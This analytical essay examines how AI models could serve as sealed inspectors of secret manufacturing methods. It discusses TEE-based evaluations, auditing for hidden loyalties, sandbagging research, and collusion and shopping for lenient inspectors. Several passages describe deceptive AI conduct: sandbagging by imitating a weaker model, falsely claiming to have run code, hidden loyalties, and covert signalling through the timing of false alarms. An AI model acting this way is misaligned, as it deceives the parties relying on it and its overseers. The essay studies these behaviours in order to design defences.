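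Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions from MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that let each side submit material and approve the other's code before anything ran.

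Both sides might also want to keep parts of their code secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party black out those parts if software can confirm that they call only functions from an approved list. Because none of those functions can send data out, the other side knows that the hidden code can't either, even without reading it.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers. AVERI's staff themselves decrypted and judged the answers to their questions.

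An earlier project in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material, namely the old open model GPT-2 and a five-row sample of a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot showed that organisations would put real secrets into such a system. Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle had shifted from computing cost to the human work of legal agreements and code review.

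The pilot had acknowledged shortcomings. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code or hold all of it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The operating system builds weren't independently reproducible, because they take private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

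Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the machine. This arrangement helped a good deal if an evaluator trusted Google and worried only about accidental leaks. It would not have helped much if the evaluator thought Google might cheat. I think the technical report's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong for this version.

The pilot also didn't test an AI inspector, because the model was being examined and people did the judging. It does show that a closed model can read secret material on a machine designed to keep that material from the model's owner. In a sale, the seller's files would replace the questions. The buyer and seller would still need to run sealed cases through the TEE to find out whether the model values methods well.

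### Looking inside a closed model

Sealed cases test only a model's answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting evaluators also examine its internals by requesting specific measurements through a standard interface. The paper describes three ways to deploy such a system, each of which divides trust differently between the parties.

Its analysis rates the hardware as ready for production, but the measuring interface is still a design that someone has to build and test.

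A trial of a similar design suggests that the slowdown would be bearable. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran tools for inspecting internals on a model with about 744 billion parameters. TEE protection slowed the work by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% in ordinary use. Most of the difference arose because the tools make the main processor send the graphics chips many small instructions, and every message between them must be encrypted. The report comes from Tinfoil, whose platform hosted the trial, so independent measurements would be useful.

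According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current TEEs are typically unsuitable for models whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place. An inspector for a manufacturing method doesn't need a model that large, so existing systems will probably be enough for a buyer and seller.

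### Showing that nothing is left

The best evidence of erasure is how a TEE handles its memory. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip creates a new encryption key each time the TEE starts, encrypts everything in memory with it, and destroys the key when the TEE stops. Software inside the TEE encrypts anything written to disk, using keys that exist only in that memory. Any data left in memory or on disk after the TEE stops is therefore unreadable.

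Both parties can check the attested code in advance to confirm that it writes no logs, doesn't update the model's weights, and can send out only the verdict.

In the pilot's design, the host's only special power is turning off the TEE, but the host could also leave it running with the secret in memory. The plan should therefore have the code overwrite the files and end the session itself as soon as it has released the verdict.

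The plan should also list the exceptions to deletion, because "nothing survives" is false for a plan that keeps a log. A sealed warning about defects has to be kept until the buyer pays, and an encrypted log for disputes has to be kept longer. Each needs its own deletion date and a named person who holds the key.

Nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere. *Auditor in a box* distinguishes showing that an agreed process ran from showing that nothing else was going on. Attestation shows only the first, and only for one machine. If someone recorded the machine's electrical signals during the session, or the seller left an unencrypted backup on a shared drive, the attestation would look the same.

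Researchers are working on stronger evidence. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND that uses memory challenges or cryptographic proofs of erasure to check what a data centre is doing. In one kind of challenge, the checker fills the machine's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it back. A machine that answers correctly and quickly enough has no room left for the old contents. This could confirm that the secret is gone from that machine's memory, but it couldn't rule out that someone copied it beforehand.

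## When one side has trained the inspector

A general open-weight model may know little about industrial furnaces. A seller with thirty years of furnace records could train one that judges furnace methods far better, and so could a buyer with records of its own. If either side offers its model as the inspector, the other has to weigh the extra expertise against the risk of a slant (a systematic lean of the verdict towards one party), which attestation can't detect.

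An inspector trained by the seller may be too generous, since the seller earns 4 million from every yes. One trained by the buyer may undervalue the seller's methods so that the buyer pays less, or may use an ordinary-looking verdict to pass the buyer a fact about the secret. Even a model trained honestly may favor its maker, because it learned from one side's records.

### What a slant costs

Take the method on sale for 4 million again, worth 10 million, 2 million or nothing with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the inspector passes every good method, but also passes the 2-million one with probability q and the worthless one with probability r. The buyer's average gain, in millions, is

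0.3 × 6 − 0.5q × 2 − 0.2r × 4 = 1.8 − 1.0q − 0.8r

If everything passes, q and r are both 1 and the gain is zero, the same as buying without inspection.

Suppose the inspector rejects all bad methods but also rejects good ones with probability s. The seller's average revenue falls from 1.2 million to 1.2(1 − s) million, and the buyer's gain falls from 1.8 million to 1.8(1 − s) million. A seller who has the 10-million method loses 4s million on average.

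| Inspector | Buyer's average gain (millions) | Seller's average revenue (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Passes half of the bad methods | 0.90 | 2.60 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 4.00 |
| Rejects a quarter of the good methods | 1.35 | 0.90 |

A generous inspector moves money from the buyer to the seller. A harsh one costs both of them money because good sales fall through, so a buyer has no reason to train one unless the rejections bring the buyer some other benefit, such as a lower price. If the inspector rejects a quarter of good methods at 4 million but none at 3 million, a seller with a good method expects 0.75 × 4 = 3 million either way and may as well ask for 3. The buyer's average gain then rises to 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 million.

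The buyer in the table never does worse than zero, but only because it would have broken even buying without an inspection. The more doubtful buyer from earlier, who put the chances of the 10-million and 2-million methods at 0.25 and 0.55, can lose money. Its gain with a slanted inspector is 1.5 − 1.1q − 0.8r million, which falls to −0.4 million when the inspector passes every method.

The inspector's bias can also be very narrow. The seller only needs the inspector to approve one method, so it could judge every sealed test case correctly and still approve the seller's method when it is worthless.

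### A false alarm with a message in it

A reader of the open-source prototype's announcement suggested using a closed model to prevent rehearsal, but pointed out a drawback. Suppose a regulator trusts the model and an AI developer doesn't. The model could check whether the developer uses some secret training technique, falsely report something illegal if so, and otherwise report that all is well. The developer would win the appeal, but by then the regulator would know about the technique.

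The reader replied to this objection that only a few bits leak even in the worst case, and that this may be acceptable. The reader is right about the amount for a single yes-or-no answer, but one bit can be the whole secret, as with the vanadium question.

The reply is weaker when sessions repeat. Suppose the audit runs every week for a year, and an honest inspector would raise about two false alarms in that time. A dishonest one can raise no more than two, so that the developer sees nothing odd in the number, and send its message through the choice of weeks. There is 1 way to raise no alarms, 52 ways to raise one and 1,326 ways to raise two, which makes 1,379 patterns, or about 10.4 bits a year.

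The inspector can use this code only if it knows which week it is. The plan can withhold the date, but dated files may reveal it. It would be safer to settle appeals before the regulator learns of any alarm. If each alarm stays inside the TEE until a model that the regulator didn't train has checked the appeal, most false alarms will never reach the regulator. The log of appeals would also have to stay hidden from the regulator.

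In a sale, a false verdict usually hurts the buyer, who loses the price after a false yes or misses a good purchase after a false no. But an "unsure" can tell the buyer that a method is valuable without committing it to pay. Suppose the sale is automatic after a yes, the earlier safeguard against a buyer who would rather develop its own version. A buyer-trained inspector could answer "unsure" to every 10-million method and "no" to the rest. The buyer would then know when its own research was worth starting and would never pay the seller. With the costs and odds assumed earlier, that research brings in 6.2 million whenever such a method is possible, or 0.3 × 6.2 = 1.86 million on average, slightly more than the 1.8 million from honest purchases.

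Allowing only yes and no answers would stop this. To signal anything, the inspector would have to say yes to some methods, and each yes would cost the buyer 4 million.

### A lean that nobody planned

A buyer might train the inspector on its past purchasing decisions. The buyer knows how the methods it bought turned out but not the ones it rejected, so its records include bad purchases but no missed opportunities. A model trained on them would probably be too cautious. The seller's records could have the opposite fault if its engineers wrote up successful projects at length and abandoned ones in half a page. The model might then treat a long file as a sign of a good method.

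Nobody seems to have measured this in a model that appraises secrets, but models pick up habits that their makers didn't intend. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary training can unintentionally produce a preference for certain brands or viewpoints. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages, a habit that researchers traced to its training data.

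*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a habit that would be more worrying in an inspector. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. The researchers' own test prompts showed no sign of this, and only a large automated search for prompts had exposed it. An inspector with this habit could report that it had recalculated the energy savings when it had only copied the seller's figures. That would favour the seller even if the buyer had trained the model.

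A broad bias is much easier to find than one that appears only with one seller or one ingredient. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, describes systematic political bias as relatively simple to detect in standard evaluations. Similarly, an inspector that is too cautious about everything would reject too many of the good methods among the sealed cases.

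### Searching for a hidden aim

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The paper mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

Researchers study detection through auditing games, in which they give a model a hidden aim and ask auditors to find it. In the game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the aim.

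An AI auditor did worse at the same game. It could chat with the model, analyse data and examine the model's internals, but *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that it succeeded in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early theory. Running many auditors in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Access to the training data seems to matter a lot. According to Anthropic, the internal tools that had helped auditors win its earlier games worked by letting them trace odd behaviour back to the data behind it. In a 2026 game, auditors examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had one hidden motive behind dozens of quirks, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without the training data, they found the motive less than 3% of the time.

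A new tool, the natural language autoencoder, raised this to between 12% and 15%. One copy of the model describes its internal activity in writing, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions can still be wrong, and sometimes include details missing from the original text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims, but found that training the tool for longer could make it worse at some auditing tasks.

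A buyer or seller might find *AuditBench* more encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI auditor ten guesses at each model's behaviour. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58%. The average across all tools was 22% on the models that revealed the least. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the test doesn't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none.

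### When the inspector pretends to be less able

A buyer-trained inspector that undervalues good methods would be sandbagging (hiding what it can do). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test of whether auditors can detect this. One team prepared five models from Llama 3.3 70B, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tasks. It also gave models harmless oddities, such as too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

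| Phase | What the auditing team could do | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read transcripts, try prompts, and use probes that look for signs of deception inside the model | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Also train the models on up to 16 correct answers per test | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors missed a sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. The sandbaggers were hard to spot because they imitated the answers of a real, weaker model. To the seller, an inspector that sandbagged this way would look like one that doesn't understand catalysts.

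Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Training could still help the seller. If both sides agreed to train the inspector on a few correctly valued methods before the session, that might remove any sandbagging without anyone having to prove it was there. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models may be easier to restore than ones whose sandbagging arose in some other way.

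Auditors do better when the model does not try to hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and cleared both innocent ones. A party that deliberately slants an inspector will probably try to hide the bias.

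### Comparing the inspector with its original

If the seller started from a public open-weight model, the buyer can compare the seller's version with the original. Unlike most auditors, the buyer also knows that a disloyal inspector would favour the seller. This knowledge helps only a little if the buyer can't examine the model's internals. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested models that favoured one politician in certain situations. Auditors who could only test the models from outside found more once they knew whom the model favoured, but still not much.

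Talaei and colleagues' method looks for a hidden preference without knowing what it is. They attach a small set of adjustable numbers, called a cartridge, to the original model and train only the cartridge, so that the combination imitates the suspected model. The training minimises, on average over ordinary prompts x,

KL(π_B(· | x) ‖ π_α(· | x))

where π_B gives the suspected model's probabilities for the next word, π_α gives those of the original with the cartridge, and KL measures how far apart they are. The cartridge is too small to copy every difference, so it copies the most consistent ones. If the suspected model has a hidden preference, the combination tends to express it much more openly.

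One test model secretly favoured Fanta. An automated auditor identified this preference in 33% of its sessions with the model alone and in all of its sessions with the model and add-on combined. For a hidden preference for owls, the rate rose from 37% to 70%. Larger add-ons did much worse, apparently because they had enough capacity to copy the differences that masked the preference. The main tests used a model with only 3 billion parameters, and Talaei and colleagues attribute part of the success to a similarity between the cartridge and the way they had introduced the preferences. A preference for a seller's furnace methods could therefore be harder to bring out.

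Kane and colleagues start from a suspicion instead. They write blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and briefly train the model on them, while allowing only a small fraction p of the adjustable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour tends to pick it up faster. They compare the result with training in which all the parameters can change:

R = (score with fraction p) ÷ (score with all parameters)

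With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for Qwen's false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the earlier search had not found in Qwen.

One of Kane and colleagues' test models closely resembles an inspector. It left out obvious dangers only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answer. Ten ways of provoking the model couldn't distinguish it from an honest version, but limited training could. A buyer could write examples of an inspector praising this seller's worthless methods and train both the seller's model and the original on them. If the seller's model learned faster, the buyer would have reason to investigate but not proof, since honest training on furnace records also changes a model. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

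In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a single add-on across hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known habit, to make a variant describe its own habit. The add-on also works on variants it was not trained on. When they ran *AuditBench*, an auditor with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the real improvement may be small.

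The add-on revealed 16 of 52 planted habits in a replica of the model from Marks's game, compared with 2 without it, but it never revealed the aim behind them. That might still be enough for a buyer, because if an inspector describes itself as generous towards one company's files, the buyer doesn't need to know why.

No audit of this kind can prove that a model is free of hidden behaviour. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that hidden behaviour in some neural networks can escape even very general detection methods.

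### How far each side can rely on the other's model

If the seller trained the inspector, the buyer can believe a no, because no seller would train it to reject the seller's own good methods, but a yes needs more support. If the buyer trained the inspector, the seller has to worry that it will reject good methods or send the buyer hidden signals.

| Access to the other side's model | Buyer with a seller-trained inspector | Seller with a buyer-trained inspector |
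|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Treat a yes as the seller's own claim | Agree to one session with a yes-or-no verdict, or refuse |
| Training records, but no weights | Look for one-sided data, without knowing whether the list is complete | The same |
| Weights, but no training records | Rule out a broad slant, and have some chance of finding a narrow one | Try the real method in private before the session |
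| Both | Repeat the training and use the resulting model | The same |

The weights are especially useful to the seller, which can run the inspector on its own machine with its real files, change one secret detail that doesn't affect the value, and see whether the verdict changes. If replacing vanadium with an equally good metal turns a no into a yes, the inspector may be signalling through its verdict. This test works only if the step that reads the files never receives the buyer's private annex, as in the short plan.

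Training records would help both sides. The same study of narrow loyalties found that monitoring the training data could detect what outside testing missed. But reading the data isn't always enough. Talaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which preferences passed from one model to another through text that never mentioned those preferences. A seller who trained the inspector on text generated by its own AI sales assistant could unknowingly pass on a preference this way. Banerjee and Aarne consider audits of both data and models significantly underdeveloped.

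The parties should also run the original model on the sealed cases, because the seller's specialised version may not be worth using. Suppose the original passes 15% of bad methods by accident, so the buyer's average gain is 0.85 × 1.8 = 1.53 million. Suppose also that the seller's version makes no accidental errors, but a fraction t of sellers with bad methods would slant it undetected. The buyer's average gain is then 1.8(1 − t) million, so the seller's version is better only if t is below 15%.

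If 30% of these sellers would try to slant the model, an audit that caught 58% of the slants would reduce t to 12.6%, and the buyer should accept the specialised model. If the audit caught only 22%, t would be 23.4%, and the buyer should use the original.

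## When one side chooses or pays the inspector

A seller that can't train a slanted inspector can look for one. Open-weight models differ in how highly they value the same method, so a seller allowed to propose the inspector can try several and propose the one that values its method most highly. This inspector shopping produces a slant even when every available model is honest and right on average.

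### The most generous of ten

Suppose that n inspectors are equally accurate. Each one's estimate equals the method's true value plus an error, and the errors are independent, average zero and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The seller runs all n on its files and proposes the one with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate exceeds the true value by

σ × ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

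where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. For the largest error to equal z, one of the n errors must equal z and the other n − 1 must fall below it. The integral is about 1.16 for five inspectors and 1.54 for ten.

The table applies this to a method that is worth 2 million and priced at 4 million. It assumes that σ is 1 million and that an inspector says yes when its estimate is above the price.

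| Inspectors tried | Average overvaluation by the one proposed | Chance that the 2-million method passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 million | 10.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 million | 20.6% |
| 20 | 1.87 million | 36.9% |

If every owner of such a method tried ten inspectors instead of one, the buyer's average gain would fall from 1.78 to 1.59 million.

A seller gains less from shopping among inspectors who tend to make the same mistakes, because switching inspectors doesn't change an error they all share. If any two inspectors' errors have correlation ρ, the average overvaluation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. When ρ is 0.5, a seller who tries ten inspectors gains 1.09σ on average.

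A buyer can shop for a harsh inspector, but it has less information than the seller. An inspector's error is partly a bias that affects all its valuations and partly a misreading of these particular files. The seller can measure the total error by running each model on the real files. The buyer can only measure the bias, by testing models on other methods. If each part accounts for half the variance, a buyer who measured the bias perfectly would find that the harshest of ten models undervalues methods by 1.54 × √0.5 = 1.09σ, while a seller who picks the most generous of ten gets the full 1.54σ in its favor.

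### No trace of the other nine

A company that consults ten human valuers pays ten fees and shows its secret to ten people, any of whom might mention it later. With open-weight models, a seller can try ten inspectors on one suitable computer, perhaps in an afternoon. Attestation identifies the inspector that is running but doesn't reveal that the seller rejected nine others.

The seller can also shop for prompts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 AI judges, built by combining ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge received the correct answers to 600 very hard exam questions and decided whether an AI's answers matched them. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, but they differed in leniency, the share of a judge's errors that were wrong approvals. Switching models changed leniency by up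 to 56.1 percentage points. A detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9 points, and reasoning effort made no difference.

With 600 questions and 96.5% accuracy, the average judge made only about 21 errors, so the leniency figures are based on few cases. Still, accuracy alone doesn't show whether an inspector errs toward approving or rejecting. Two inspectors might each get four verdicts in a hundred wrong, but one might wrongly approve three bad methods and the other only one. When the parties run their sealed test cases, they should count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

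Companies that issue bonds can do the same with credit ratings. They sound out several agencies and publish only the most favourable rating, so investors never see the others.

The buyer could subtract 1.54 million from the estimate if it knew that the seller had tried ten inspectors, but it doesn't know how many the seller tried. If it assumes ten every time, a seller who tried only one inspector and has a method worth 5 million will usually lose the sale, which gives that seller a good reason to try several inspectors too.

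### Files written by a relative of the inspector

The seller's engineers have probably used an AI assistant to write some of their reports. If the assistant and the inspector come from the same model family, the inspector may favour the reports for that reason alone.

The bias is easiest to see when models judge their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers with their sources hidden. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

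Labeling the answers with their authors' names slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 places, so hiding names offers no protection. The judges may be responding to style or formatting. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers when the paper was published, so the paper doesn't show whose rankings were right.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour others in their family, excluding cases where a model judged its own answers. Across four older open-weight families, each family's answers won 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in that family than from the others. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, word for word. Adjusting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%, which fits the idea that models favour text that looks familiar, though the researchers don't claim to have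 shown a cause.

The evidence is less consistent for particular model families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Awuni and colleagues found the effect in Llama, but it was the smallest of the four they measured.

An inspector usually answers questions about one set of files instead of comparing rivals, which should reduce favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found less favouritism when judges answered yes-or-no questions than when they chose between two answers. Some remained even on questions that a simple program could settle, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed such a check, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they or a related model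 had written it. In a medical test, the bias was worse for questions about faults than for questions about merits, and an inspector may be asked about faults, such as whether a method damages the pipes.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect in a valuation of secret material, but a seller could exploit it by having a copy of the inspector rewrite the seller's summary. The parties can make this less useful by choosing an inspector from a model family the seller says it hasn't used, though that claim is hard to check, and by having the inspector work from test data instead of the seller's prose where possible. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each text is to the judge. With an open-weight inspector, the TEE could do this and stop the session if the files are suspiciously predictable.

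### A supervisor with something to gain

Shopping needs no cooperation from the inspector. The seller could also offer a human inspector a bribe, and economists have a standard model of such bribery.

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the economist Jean Tirole (1985) describes a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. In his example, an engineer samples the pieces a worker has made and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the owner can see every payment, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage whatever the report says. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner can safely tie the worker's pay to the report.

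This fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A report that lists few faults is worth money to the worker, who can share that money with the engineer. In Tirole's most extreme case, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner is better off not hiring an engineer.

In a sale, the buyer is the principal, the inspector is the supervisor and the seller is the agent. A false yes brings the seller 4 million, so the seller could offer a human inspector almost that much. To outbid the seller, the buyer would have to pay 4 million for every honest no. Since 70% of the methods are bad, that would cost 2.8 million on average, but inspection is worth at most 1.8 million.

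Tirole expects most hidden rewards to be something other than money, because money leaves evidence. Defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and workers make less trouble for a foreman who covers for them. Nobody has to spell out the bargain if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. According to Tirole, this is one reason organisations move supervisors around, hire outside consultants and impose rules that leave supervisors little discretion.

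An AI inspector takes these remedies to an extreme, because it has no career and after erasure it can't remember who did it a favour. But the company that supplies it has lasting relationships, so the danger moves to that company.

A commercial tie can take the place of the bribe. The seller might be a large customer of the developer's cloud business, or own shares in the developer. Riedl and Desai's shopping agent paid $25 too much because its company had such a tie, a deal with a seller. A small change in training could favour a whole industry, so the developer wouldn't need to interfere in any session.

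Repeat business can also bias an inspector. Suppose a research firm sells fifty methods a year and stops proposing any inspector that rejects too many of them. The company that supplies the inspectors will notice which versions of its model get chosen. If it keeps developing those versions, its inspectors will become more lenient over time, even if nobody at the company ever decides to favour sellers.

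Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a form of collusion in which the agent pays the supervisor not to investigate, so the supervisor has no findings to misreport. Limiting an AI inspector to a few files, or using a very small model, would have the same effect. The signed plan should therefore set a minimum amount of work as well as a maximum.

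### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying inspectors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the state regulator on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers changed four things:

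- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. It was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while the true levels were typically higher. The reported price of an audit was often less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Under the new system, auditors reported much more accurately and falsely cleared fewer plants. The plants then cut their pollution.

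The experiment also tested extra government inspections, roughly doubling them from two to four a year per plant. The extra inspections found more violations but didn't significantly reduce pollution. Duflo and colleagues think this is because there were still several steps between an inspection and a penalty. Plants under the new audit system got the random assignment, the central fee and the rechecks together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

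The closest AI equivalent is a safety audit in which the developer picks and pays the evaluator. A fixed fee can't make a model more honest, because money doesn't motivate it, but it can change the supplier's incentives. As with the cheap audits, an uncorrupted inspector may still miss the fault if the fee covers only a small model and a quick read.

### Who sends the inspectors to a missile site

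Arms control agreements show what rivals accept when neither trusts the other to choose the inspector. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a short research project published by Uppsala University, classified 99 verification arrangements from 31 agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. In agreements with more members, the parties did the inspecting in 53% of arrangements, a body created by the treaty in 26%, and an existing outside body in 21%.

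Institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, in which one party accuses another, although they handled only 21% of all arrangements. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters in hostile situations, but 13 cases are weak evidence.

Two states that inspect each other can each retaliate if the other's inspectors behave badly. A seller with one method can't retaliate against a buyer that supplies the inspector, so it has to rely on limiting what the inspector can send out. The practice of sending disputed cases to a standing institution seems easier to copy, for example when a seller claims that an inspector wrongly rejected its method.

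### Vetoes, draws and a shared bill

The simplest remedy for shopping for an inspector is a list from which each side can strike names, as is already done when choosing arbitrators. Suppose the list has five inspectors and each side strikes two. If both sides know how each inspector would value the method, the middle one remains and the average error is zero. But only the seller can run the inspectors on the real files, so the buyer knows less and should strike last. If the seller strikes the two lowest valuations and the buyer then strikes two of the remaining three at random, the inspector who remains overvalues the method by 0.55σ on average. If the buyer strikes first, the seller can keep the most generous of the remaining three, who overvalues it by 0.85σ on average.

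A random draw does better because it doesn't depend on what the seller knows, and it also helps against hidden instructions. The parties approve a pool of n models, and each secretly picks a number from 1 to n. Each publishes a hash of its number combined with random text, so the other side can't work out the number. They then reveal the numbers, add them and divide by n, and the remainder selects the model. Neither side can steer the result if the other picks at random.

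The seller must finalize its files before the draw, or it can tailor them to the model drawn. It also must not be able to withdraw after drawing a strict inspector and try again, because repeated draws would let it shop for a lenient one.

Drawing an inspector at random can't correct a bias that the whole pool shares, and the way the parties approve models can create that bias. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave one disputed essay answer from the Thai bar exam marks of 1, 7 and 8. Choosing AI judges for their agreement with the examiners' average would remove any judge that shared the strict examiner's reading of the law. A pool of inspectors could lose a minority view in the same way, such as the view that tests on small furnaces prove little.

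The buyer and seller can each pay half of a fixed fee into a joint fund before the session, with the fee the same whether the inspector answers yes or no. This achieves little if one side still picks the inspector, because the supplier will care more about getting the next job than about who paid for this one. The same problem arises if the buyer purchases fifty methods a year and the seller sells only one. If the inspector is drawn at random as well, the supplier has little reason to please either side.

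The supplier could also earn an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's, but the bonus should depend on sealed test cases. If it depended on how real purchases turned out, the supplier would lose money only for a mistaken yes, and its inspectors would become too cautious, like a model trained on a buyer's purchasing records.

Rechecking a sample of sessions works mainly against suppliers. If a second inspection covers 20% of sessions and always finds a false pass, a seller who cheats once has an 80% chance of escaping. A supplier who lets through ten bad methods has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰), and if caught could lose its place in the pool. Erasure makes rechecking harder than in Gujarat, where inspectors could return to the same chimneys a week later. To make a recheck possible, the seller would have to keep an encrypted copy of its files that matches the signed hashes, and agree in advance to a second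 session.

### Five inspectors, fewer than five opinions

The parties could also use several inspectors and let the majority decide. Suppose each of five inspectors is compromised independently with probability 0.1. The probability that at least three are is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

If all five are compromised together or not at all, the probability stays at 0.1 and the other four inspectors add nothing.

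The truth probably lies in between. Suppose that with probability ρ either all five are compromised or none is, and otherwise each is compromised independently. Any two then have correlation ρ, and the chance of a compromised majority is 0.1ρ + 0.009(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.56, that chance is about 6%.

That figure comes from measurements of honest errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs with known results. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

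Researchers often convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is now the average correlation between two judges' errors. As n grows, n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 judges that labelled products for online shops.

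| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 small open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

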